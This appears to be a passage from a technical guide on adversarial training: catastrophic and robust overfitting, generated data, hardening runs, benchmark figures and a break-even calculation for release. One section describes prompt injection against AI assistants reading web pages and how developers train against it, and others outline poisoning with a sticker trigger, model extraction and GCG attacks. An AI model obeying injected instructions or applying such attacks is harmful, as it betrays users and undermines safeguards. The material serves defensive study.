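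The failure can also be sudden, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy may rise for many epochs under both PGD and the single-step attack. Then, within an epoch or so, accuracy under PGD drops towards zero while accuracy under the single-step attack jumps. Training has distorted the network's loss so that one full step does not cause an error, but shorter steps still do.

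This collapse will look like a success if the team logs only accuracy against the training attack. After every epoch, the team should also run a short PGD attack on a few hundred validation inputs. If accuracy collapses, the team can return to the last good weights and resume training with more attack steps. Huang and colleagues use three steps for ImageNet, so each batch needs four passes.

### Extra and generated data

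Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. With too little, the model shows robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on the test set falls while the training loss keeps improving and clean accuracy stays steady. Huang and colleagues consider generated data the most effective remedy so far. A diffusion model, a kind of image generator, learns from the original training images and produces millions more, and the classifier then trains on adversarial versions of them.

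The paper's own addition is a second use of the generator, a frozen diffusion model. During training, an extra loss term pulls the classifier's internal features for an altered picture towards the diffusion model's features for the original. The deployed classifier doesn't need the diffusion model, so predictions take no longer. The table gives the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

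| Training method | Network | Generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| With diffusion features | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 89.18% | 57.71% |
| With generated data | WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| With generated data | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
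| With both | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 93.17% | 67.86% |
| With both | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |

Generated data accounts for most of the improvement, although the runs with more images also trained for longer. The diffusion features add about half a percentage point of robust accuracy with 20 million images. They help more on ImageNet, where they raised one network's robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42% at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

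Other recent additions also bring small gains. *S2O* (2026), which uses statistics of the network's weights, added 1.45 points to a strong TRADES recipe when tested with 20 steps of PGD, an easier test than AutoAttack.

The highest scores come from larger runs. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 500 million samples and reached 73.71% accuracy under attack. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported that the most robust network on RobustBench for this threat model was a modified one of the same size, at 75.28%. That network still misclassifies about a quarter of the small, ten-class images under attack.

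A team with a limited budget can learn from how Bartoldson and colleagues divided their compute between model size and data. With the same training compute as the previous record holder, they trained a model less than a third the size on more data and gained about a point of robust accuracy. They also estimate that halving a model from its most compute-efficient size requires only about 10% more training compute, which a busy service would soon recover because the smaller model needs less compute for each prediction.

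Scaling up has limits, since their fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy and they estimate that matching human performance would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Part of the gap comes from invalid test pictures. Of the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network misclassified, they judged 727 invalid because the change had made the original label doubtful or wrong. The exact share is uncertain because the only labellers were GPT-4 and three members of the research team.

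Generated pictures aren't available for every task, and a generator of loan records or program files would have to follow the validity rules described earlier. Collecting more ordinary data is a weak substitute for adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models against six kinds of attack that required no access to the model beyond queries, and found that ten times as much training data reduced attack success by only 3.2% on average.

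### A hardening run with a toolkit trainer

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), TextAttack and AdvBox can all run adversarial training, so the team doesn't have to write the training loop, but it still has to decide how to use it. The example here is the service from the toolkit section that labels users' photographs with a PyTorch classifier.

Before changing the model, the team measures its baseline clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack, at the perturbation budget in the threat model. An undefended classifier whose robust accuracy is well above zero at 8/255 fails the control described earlier, and any comparison with that baseline is unreliable.

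The team divides the original photographs into training, validation and test sets before generating any adversarial samples. All photographs from one user, and all copies of one photograph, go into the same set. If robust accuracy is much higher on the test set than on newly collected photographs, the test set probably contains near-copies of training photographs.

**Choice of budget.** The training budget should normally match the threat model. A larger one may bring little benefit. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that raising the budget to 10/255 partway through training increased one method's AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 50.91% but cut clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%. The budget is too large for the model if the loss hardly falls or nearly every picture gets the same label. The team should also look at some altered pictures, because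 if the budget is large enough to change what people see in them, the model will learn wrong labels.

Fine-tuning trains the existing weights adversarially for some more epochs, which takes much less compute than retraining from scratch. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained networks on ImageNet for 100 epochs. Each epoch took about 20 minutes on four H100 processors, so one run took around 33 hours. If clean accuracy drops sharply at the start and doesn't recover, the learning rate may be too high. If robust accuracy levels off far below published results for a similar network, full retraining may be worth the extra compute.

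The trainer needs a wrapped model, an attack and the fraction of each batch to alter. The attack must act on the same model that the trainer is updating. If it points to a saved copy, every batch will contain samples made against the old weights, and the run will amount to training on a fixed dataset with extra computation. The sign of this mistake is that training accuracy under attack soon approaches clean accuracy, while a fresh attack on the current weights still succeeds.

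**Stopping rule.** Goodfellow and colleagues used error on adversarial validation samples to decide when to stop training, because it was still changing after ordinary validation error had levelled off. The team should do the same with fresh samples. If robust validation accuracy is 47% after 20 epochs, 51% after 40 and 48% after 60, the team keeps the weights from epoch 40. A fall in robust validation accuracy while training loss improves indicates robust overfitting.

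Finally, the team attacks the chosen model on the untouched test set, with methods not used in training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) offers a reasonable pattern. It used the fast gradient sign method, PGD with 20 and with 100 steps, and a Carlini–Wagner attack. It counted an image as robust only if none of these attacks fooled the model, and reported AutoAttack results separately.

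Bartoldson and colleagues say that accuracy under their 40-step PGD attack tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack. A gap of ten points would suggest that the model had learned to resist PGD in particular or was masking its gradients. Models with random behavior need extra care in testing. One classifier built on frozen diffusion features had a published AutoAttack accuracy of 46.0%, which fell to 17.3% when Huang and colleagues averaged the attack over the model's random draws.

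### Do cheap samples protect against realistic attacks?

For tables, text and program files, a realistic adversarial sample can take far longer to make than an unrealistic one. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training a model on unrealistic samples protects it against realistic attacks.

In the text tests, a small language model was trained for one ordinary epoch and four epochs on adversarial samples. The low-compute attack, DeepWordBug, replaces characters and produces obvious typos. The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. In the botnet tests, the low-compute attack was plain PGD, and the realistic attack was FENCE, which keeps related traffic features consistent.

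The malware detector was a random forest, so the researchers retrained it on fixed sets made from 1,500 malicious programs. The realistic attack on it was AIMED, which edits a program and runs it to check that it still works. The samples that took less compute to make came from PGD on a substitute neural network. The table shows robust accuracy against the realistic attack in each row.

| Task | Realistic attack | No hardening | Hardened with cheap samples | Hardened with realistic samples |
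|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

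Training on samples that take little compute to generate gave slight protection for text, complete protection for botnet detection and almost none for malware detection. The malware gain of 0.58 points is well within sampling error for about 1,000 test files. Two versions of MoEvA2, the genetic attack described earlier, did no better, although one of them followed the validity rules for the features.

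Generating more unrealistic samples didn't help either. Using four times as many left the malware result unchanged, and extending the text training from 5 to 20 epochs never made DeepWordBug as effective for hardening as TextFooler. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a small batch of unrealistic samples brings no improvement, a large one won't.

They explain the differences by comparing how the attacks change an input. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Between the low-compute and the realistic attack, it averaged 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets but only 0.39 for malware. Both botnet attacks also changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. Similar direction isn't enough for full protection, though, because the text attacks scored about 0.9 and protection was still partial. TextFooler's samples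 were more widely spread than DeepWordBug's, so DeepWordBug's left many kinds of change uncovered.

The botnet result is weaker than it looks because robust accuracy, as in TabularBench, covers only the malicious class and so ignores false alarms. The paper's only measure on unaltered traffic is the area under the ROC curve, which for Rbot was about 64%, not far above the 50% of random guessing. The robust accuracies in the paper's text, such as 99.70%, also differ slightly from those in its table.

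TextFooler is not fully realistic, since Morris and colleagues found that some of its edits change a review's meaning. Even so, hardening a model with TextFooler also raised its robust accuracy on film reviews against PWWS, another synonym attack, from 12.22% to 27.51%. Hardening with DeepWordBug raised it to 19.57%.

The time needed to generate realistic samples varies greatly. TextFooler took 0.7 seconds per sample and DeepWordBug 0.15, but the time saved hardly justifies DeepWordBug's weaker protection. AIMED took 45.3 seconds, against 0.002 for PGD, so 1,500 samples needed about 19 hours. That is feasible for one round of training but not for every batch. When realistic samples take this long to generate, a team should first make a few hundred for testing, then try hardening with a faster attack, and train on realistic samples only if robust accuracy against the realistic attack doesn't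 improve.

### What became of the other defences in AdvBox

Goodman and colleagues list six defences in AdvBox: adversarial training, feature squeezing, spatial smoothing, label smoothing, Gaussian augmentation and thermometer encoding. Of these, only adversarial training is still a main defence.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.37 becomes three ones followed by seven zeros. Small changes in brightness often leave the row the same, but the encoding hindered attackers mainly because the jump between levels has no useful gradient. It was one of the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke in 2018, and they did so by replacing the jump with a smooth approximation.

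Feature squeezing, covered in the previous section as a detector, can also preprocess inputs. Researchers evaded it in 2017 with attacks designed for it. Spatial smoothing similarly alters the input, replacing each pixel with a typical value from its neighbourhood. Both methods can still remove crude noise, so they may be useful in a service for ordinary image quality.

Gaussian augmentation trains the model on inputs with random noise. This helps little, as the noise-trained digit network in the first section showed. Random noise is more useful in certified defences, which average predictions over many noisy copies of an input. According to Huang and colleagues, these defences are often much slower at prediction or less robust to actual attacks than adversarially trained models.

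Label smoothing trains the model toward slightly less than full certainty, such as 90% instead of 100%. On its own, it mainly shrinks the gradients that an attack needs. It is still used as a minor part of adversarial training, and Bartoldson and colleagues use it at a strength of 0.1.

Teams should treat the five toolkit options other than adversarial training as preprocessing or training aids. A team that uses one must attack the model with that component in place during the fresh test.

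### Adversarially trained assistants in production

The best-documented production cases are AI assistants that read web pages, emails or files for a user. This material may contain a prompt injection, text written to make the assistant follow an outsider's instructions. The outsider can write anything, so there is no perturbation budget, but developers harden the models similarly, by showing them injected instructions during training and rewarding them for continuing with the user's task.

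*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. Its researchers built conversations in which the assistant uses a tool and meets an injection. They paired each conversation with a safe response that stayed close to what the original model would have written, to limit any loss of quality. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs and combined this with reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour without needing a written answer. The training and test sets used different conversation histories and sensitive details, the same precaution as splitting photographs by source.

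OpenAI shipped a newly adversarially trained model for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas after its automated testing found a new class of injections. The company trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning, which lets it learn from its own successes and failures. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it continuously trains updated agents against its best automated attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently work. As in the min-max loop, the agent trains on fresh attacks against the current model rather than on a fixed list of known injections.

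OpenAI doesn't expect the loop to eliminate prompt injection, which it considers "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported in December. OpenAI's published account of the update describes the method but is weak evidence of how much the training helped, because it covers the new model and stronger surrounding safeguards together.

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning on simulated web content that contains prompt injections. It reported an attack success rate of 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in browser use and called this still a meaningful risk. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's later figures for Claude Opus 5, which resisted the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

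Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but a small sample can't establish a rate of zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence. Real attackers also choose their attempts after seeing what fails, so even that limit may be too low.

None of these figures isolates the effect of adversarial training. Anthropic's support page for its browser extension lists training alongside classifiers that scan incoming content, limits on what the assistant can access, blocked sites, and confirmation before risky actions. To measure the effect of training, a developer would have to run the same new attacks on the model before and after training, with every other safeguard unchanged.

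## Where adversarial training falls short as a security measure

### The cost in accuracy on ordinary inputs

Hardening usually makes a model less accurate on clean inputs. Papers on new methods report the hardened model's clean accuracy but rarely the same network's accuracy after ordinary training, so readers can't see the loss. Bunzel estimated the loss for 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard by looking up the published accuracy of an ordinary network with a matching architecture. The table gives the averages, including those for CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

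| Data and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points lost against matched network | Points lost, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

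A loss of 7.59 points means about 76,000 extra mistakes in every million ordinary pictures.

The last column matters because many hardened networks have no published ordinary counterpart. For those, Bunzel used a related network as a proxy, such as WideResNet-40-8 for the larger WideResNet-70-16. Proxies make up 94 of the 184 matches. ImageNet has none, so its 8.52-point loss doesn't depend on them. Exact matches alone give a slightly larger loss on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one on CIFAR-100, though the CIFAR-100 figure comes from only ten models. Even exact matches are imperfect, because the ordinary networks' developers may have used different training recipes.

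A team that can choose any model gives up more clean accuracy by choosing a robust one. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model on record. On ImageNet the gap is 13.06 points. MixedNUTS, which mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest gap on CIFAR-10, at 4.27 points.

### How often the best models still fail

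The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list, the 75.28% network from the previous section, misclassifies 6.4% of images without an attack. AutoAttack makes it misclassify another 18.3%, for a total of about one in four. The best ImageNet model reaches 62.12% robust accuracy at half that perturbation budget, and the best CIFAR-100 model reaches only 44.78%.

Progress has been slow. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, listed a leading CIFAR-10 model at 65.88% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record from 71.07% to 73.71% in 2024, and the 75.28% model dates from the same year.

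Papers from 2026 differ slightly on who holds the record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson's network first, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), an October review of provably robust networks, gives that network's result, rounded to 74%, as the state of the art. Neither reports anything above 75.28%. The newest model in Bunzel's data is also from 2024, so the leaderboard may have received few entries since then.

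### Attacks the model wasn't trained on

Each of these figures applies to one kind of change, usually the kind the model saw in training. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in total. Three types limited the l1, l2 or l-infinity distance. The other six shifted colours, moved pixels slightly, stretched the picture, altered its JPEG encoding in two ways, or limited the change by a learned measure of how different the pictures look to people.

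Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each model with a specialist, a small network trained against exactly that attack:

score = 100 × (model's accuracy under the attack) / (specialist's accuracy under the attack)

Each score is a model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the specialist's accuracy, so a model that gets 30% right where the specialist gets 60% scores 50. The best model averaged 67.76 over all 180 attacks, but when each model was scored only on its worst attack, the best score was 3.30. Since a specialist can't exceed 100% accuracy, the model with that score got at most 3.3% of pictures right under its worst attack, while guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

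Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist, and no model averaged more than 38.48 on the stretching attack. In separate tests, the usual ways to improve robustness didn't fix the worst case. Adding a million generated pictures raised a small network's average score but left its worst score about the same. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst one. The two larger networks generally did worse than the two smaller ones.

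The worst-case score is harsh because a single bad result out of 180 determines it. It is the right measure when an attacker can use any of these methods. If a service's input format rules some of them out, the team should leave those out of the calculation.

### Training against several attacks, and against new ones

A team can train a model against several attacks together and measure its union accuracy, which counts an input as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it. Suppose a model withstands an l1 attack on six of ten pictures and an l-infinity attack on six, but withstands both on only three. Its union accuracy is 30%, half its accuracy against either attack alone.

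In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained one network against l1 changes and another against l-infinity changes, then looked for useful models along a path between the two networks' weights. The final model has several versions of its most sensitive layers, called experts, and a router that picks one for each input. An attacker could steer the router towards an expert that is weak against the attack in use, so Zhang and Wang excluded experts with a serious weakness against any of the three distances. Union accuracy was higher than with the best earlier method, by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

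New attacks also appear after deployment. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 model against l2 changes, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs on each new attack in turn. The table gives accuracy under each attack, where "spatial" means small shifts in pixel positions.

| Training so far | Clean | l2 | Spatial | l-infinity | Colour | Union of all four |
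|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 only | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 1.24% |
| Then spatial | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 5.87% |
| Then l-infinity | 87.99% | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% | 7.74% |
| Then colour | 90.41% | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% |
| All four in turn, with old attacks replayed and a penalty | 87.62% | 68.14% | 58.50% | 36.39% | 72.35% | 34.92% |

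The first model withstood the l2 attack on about 70% of pictures and the spatial attack on 2%. Fine-tuning on the spatial attack fixed that weakness but lowered l2 robustness by 24 percentage points. After training on all four attacks in turn, the model withstood all of them on only 2.49% of pictures. Fine-tuning on the newest attack alone is therefore not a safe fix.

The last row adds two remedies. Replay continues training on earlier attacks, most often those that still cause the highest loss, and a penalty discourages large changes in the model's logits when an attack alters the input. Replay alone gave a union accuracy of 29.44%, and the penalty added 5.48 points. The whole sequence took 26.86 hours. Training from scratch on the strongest of the four attacks for each image took 61.09 hours and reached 37.44%. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave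 better results than fine-tuning.

The penalty also helps a little against attacks the team has never seen. An l-infinity model had a union accuracy of 1.31% across 12 attack types. The best of several penalties, which was based on random noise, raised this to 8.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.53% to 78.04%.

### Robust overfitting

A model can lose robustness even against the attack it trains on if training goes on too long, which the previous section called robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found the decline much milder at the smallest budget. A team that raises its perturbation budget for extra safety therefore needs to watch more closely for overfitting.

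The cause of robust overfitting is unsettled. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives two possible causes from earlier research: the model memorises training images that it can't classify robustly, or its training ends at weights where a slight change sharply raises the loss. The paper describes early stopping and averaging the weights over time as only partial remedies. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), robust learning can require more labelled data than standard learning even in simple settings.

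*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that the training objective can be repaired. The usual min-max formula uses one loss, typically cross-entropy, for both the attack and the training, but an attacker only needs some wrong class to score higher than the right one. In the revised version, the attack maximises the margin by which a wrong class wins, while training still minimises an ordinary loss. The work reports that this eliminates robust overfitting, though elsewhere it claims only that the method "mitigates" the problem. If the stronger claim holds for large networks, robust overfitting comes from the usual objective rather than from adversarial training itself.

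The sudden collapse of single-step training, described in the previous section, is a separate problem that researchers are still working on. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest single-step setup avoided collapse in only half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With a guard added to monitor training, all four runs avoided collapse and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Four runs are modest evidence, since a setup that fails half the time would still succeed four times in a row once in 16 tries.

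### Unequal protection across classes

Average robust accuracy can also hide a class that the model barely protects. *GF-Score* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which robust accuracy differed by more than 30 percentage points between classes, and another that found these gaps to be systematic rather than random. *FERD* (2025) also describes adversarial training as making some classes highly robust while leaving others vulnerable.

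Average robust accuracy can be misleading for security because attackers don't target all classes equally. Suppose a marketplace's image filter has an average robust accuracy of 55%, but 75% for furniture and 35% for weapons. Sellers have a reason to disguise weapons but not furniture, so the relevant figure is 35%. A change in training that raised the average by improving furniture would not help the filter catch disguised weapons.

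Researchers report accuracy on the worst class as well as the average. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the worst class for CIFAR-10, but the worst tenth of the classes for CIFAR-100, which has only 100 test images per class. With so few images, a class with 50% accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the lowest of 100 such figures will partly reflect bad luck. A team that cares about one class should collect more test inputs for it.

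Proposed remedies give difficult classes more weight in the loss, adjust the strength of the training attack for each class, or train directly for the worst-performing class. Whichever a team uses, it should check results separately for the classes that attackers want to disguise, because averages across all classes may not show whether those classes improved.

### How far more data and compute can go

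If hardened models are still weak because they are too small or have seen too few samples, scale should eventually fix them. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this idea by training networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures, then fitting a formula to the results:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. B and E also depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones. With perfect generated pictures and unlimited scale, the remaining loss corresponds to the limit of about 90% robust accuracy mentioned in the previous section.

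Matching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 computing operations. The best network tested used a little over 10^21, so the estimate extends the curve about a billionfold beyond the experiments. A better training method would change the curve's constants. The forecast is therefore good evidence that scaling up the 2024 training method is impractical, but weaker evidence for a ceiling at exactly 90%.

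People score below 100% because some attacks change what the picture shows. Removing the 727 invalid pictures mentioned in the previous section would raise the best network's accuracy from 73.71% to about 79.5%, so these pictures explain only part of its errors.

*Lipschitz Thinking*, a later paper, repeats the 90% estimate without offering a newer one. It also reports that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raises the certified accuracy of provably robust networks by about 5%, so equal gains require adding more and more data.

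Results for text are more encouraging in one respect, since larger models took relatively less compute to harden. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalysed spam classifiers built on Pythia, a family of open language models, to estimate how much adversarial training compute it took to push an attack's success rate below 10%. The attack was GCG, which uses gradients to search for text that changes the model's answer. The compute needed grew with model size raised to a power of about 0.6, while the compute for the original training grew in direct proportion to size. A model ten times larger thus took ten times as much compute to build but only about four times as much to harden. This held only when training used a strong attack, and no model trained on random text insertions reached the target.

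Increasing a model's size without adversarial training is a less reliable defense. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that attack success fell by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in a vision model's parameters, but its attacks were mostly masks, noise and other changes made without gradients. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of a reward model, which scores the quality of a text. Inserted sentences fooled the larger versions more often, but the middle size was generally the most robust. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a larger model isn't always more robust.

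### The "exponential misalignment" explanation

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest why scale has helped so little. They consider all possible images that a network gives a label such as "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They argue that this set is vastly larger than the set of images people would call cats, so any picture of a dog is very close to an image the network labels "cat".

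They compare the sets by dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary. To collect images from a network's set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident. They then measure the variance λ in each direction and calculate the participation ratio:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four directions with a variance of 1 each give 16 / 4 = 4. If one of the four has a variance of 10 instead, the result is 169 / 103, or about 1.6, because a single direction dominates.

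A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Natural photographs of one class had a dimension of about 10, while the images that an undefended network confidently placed in one class had a dimension of about 3,060. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the dimension was more than 135,000 out of 150,528, and a string of meaningless letters gave nearly the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". The name includes "exponential" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

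A simplified model shows why the number of dimensions a class fills could matter. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so the squared distance between two random CIFAR-sized images is about 3,072 / 6 = 512. If a class fills only a few dimensions, the squared distance from a random image to the class is almost as large, about 500. If the class extends in every dimension, the squared distance falls to about 50.

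The theory predicts that more robust networks should have class sets with fewer dimensions, and that random images should lie farther from those sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 networks of varying robustness. Both held on CIFAR-10, with similar trends on ImageNet. But even the most robust networks had about 250 dimensions per class, roughly 25 times as many as natural photographs. Most of the collected images looked like noise. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the sets for deer, dogs and horses had only 80 to 140 dimensions, and images from them showed recognisable animals.

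The sampling method weakens this evidence. A tiny change to a noise image is enough to make an undefended network confident about it, so the collected images are still almost pure noise, which varies in nearly every direction. The high dimension may therefore partly result from small changes fooling the network. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people would recognise a cat in many images that no collection of natural photographs contains, including those photographs with faint noise added.

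None of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the dimension of its class sets. Training one that way would directly test whether high dimension causes poor robustness. If robust accuracy rose under strong attacks, that would suggest it does. If not, high dimension would more likely be a symptom.

The 18 networks included one from Bartoldson and colleagues, who conclude that progress requires better training algorithms and architectures, not just more scale. Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial samples will persist until the set of inputs a network assigns to each class has as few dimensions as the set people assign to it. The two papers disagree about why the best networks still make errors. Salvatore and colleagues say that the changes that fool networks don't fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some do, and attribute this to an attack rule that limits only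 the size of the change. If Bartoldson and colleagues are right, some of the errors call for better tests, and changing the shape of a network's classes would not eliminate them.

Better robustness scores may not bring human-like judgement either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 21 robust ImageNet classifiers and reached the conclusion in its title. This is consistent with Salvatore and colleagues' argument that robustness requires alignment, because they don't claim that today's partial robustness guarantees alignment.

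### Is the protection worth having?

One argument for adversarial training is that few other defences have survived. RobustBench counts more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and reports that it is still unclear which approaches work. Its maintainers also invite attacks designed for particular models, so the leading entries have faced more scrutiny than most defences. Some settings of adversarial training mask gradients, but well-tested versions have kept much of their measured robustness. An undefended network often has a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255, while the hardened CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's list average 53%. An attacker who has a hardened model's weights must therefore accept many failures or make larger changes to the input, which other checks may detect.

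Sceptics answer that robust accuracy measures resistance to attacks that follow a set rule, which real attackers can ignore. As the section on live services described, fraudsters often rely on crude changes and familiar tricks. The spatial attack fooled an l2-hardened model on almost every picture. Talluri ranks the belief that resisting a fixed set of attacks makes a model safe as the most consequential untested assumption in the field. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean inputs, which affects ordinary users whether or not anyone attacks.

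Much of the disagreement comes down to how many successes the attacker needs. Suppose someone has the weights of the 75.28% model and several suitable pictures, each with the same independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.7528^n

If a model blocks three in four adversarial pictures, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who submits five has about a 76% chance of getting at least one through. With ten, the chance is about 94%. If a single prohibited image or false identity check does serious harm, the model alone offers little protection. The same block rate is more useful against a spammer who needs thousands of messages to get through, because it removes most of the profit.

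Hardening a model against small changes to its input removes a practical attack if those changes are the attacker's easiest route, as they can be when the service uses a public model, as with Gmail's file-type detector. Where a rotated picture or a reworded message already works, the team would achieve more with the same effort by training on those changes. The evidence supports adversarial training as one layer of defence against attacks the team has named and tested, but not as proof that a service is secure.

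### Threats that adversarial training does not address

Adversarial training is a defence against evasion, and it leaves several other threats untouched.

In a poisoning attack, an attacker might slip pictures of weapons into the training data, each with a small yellow sticker and the label "toy". Adversarial training treats those labels as correct, so it can train the model to follow the attacker's rule, and even to do so reliably when the pictures change slightly. The defence is to control where the data comes from and to check the labels.

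Adversarial training does not address model extraction. An attacker can still query a hardened model, collect its answers and use them to train a copy. Defenses against extraction include limiting queries and returning less detailed scores.

Adversarial training does not fix faults in the software around the model. A flaw in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lets a malicious model file run code, however robust the team's own model is. Image-scaling attacks can also still exploit the service's resizing step after the model is hardened.

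## Deciding whether to release the hardened model and keeping it tested

### A break-even calculation

A hardened model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs and fewer on attacked ones, so whether to release it depends on how many inputs attackers alter and how much harm each successful attack does. Bunzel compares the lost accuracy to an insurance premium: losing 2 points may be worth the protection, but losing 10 may make the model unusable.

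The most robust CIFAR-10 network from the previous section has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary model on record has 99.5% clean accuracy, and the calculation assumes that every attack on it succeeds. If q is the share of inputs under attack, the two models make equally many errors when:

0.005(1 − q) + q = 0.064(1 − q) + 0.2472q

Solving this gives q = 0.059 / (0.059 + 0.7528), or about 7.3%. If attackers alter fewer than one input in 14, the ordinary model makes fewer errors than the hardened one. A spam filter may well receive that much hostile input, but a service that labels holiday photographs almost certainly doesn't.

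Counting errors treats a mislabelled cat and a successful fraud as equally bad. With a cost ratio k, the break-even share becomes:

q = a / (a + k · r)

Here a is the clean accuracy lost and r is the robust accuracy gained. If an error on an attacked input is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, q falls to 0.078%, or about one input in 1,280. The table repeats the calculation for each of Bunzel's four lists, comparing the most robust model with the best ordinary model for the same data.

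| Data and budget | Ordinary model, clean | Hardened model, clean | Hardened model, robust | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 99.50% | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.4% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.3% | 0.08% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16.4% | 0.20% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% | 31.9% | 0.47% |

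The calculation assumes that the ordinary model scores 0% under attack, which is realistic if the attacker has its weights but too pessimistic if outsiders can only send queries. If the ordinary model withstood half of the attacks, the 7.3% would rise to 18.9%. The calculation also assumes that attackers stay within the budget. Against a rotated picture, which falls outside it, r may be close to zero, and the hardened model would then only add errors.

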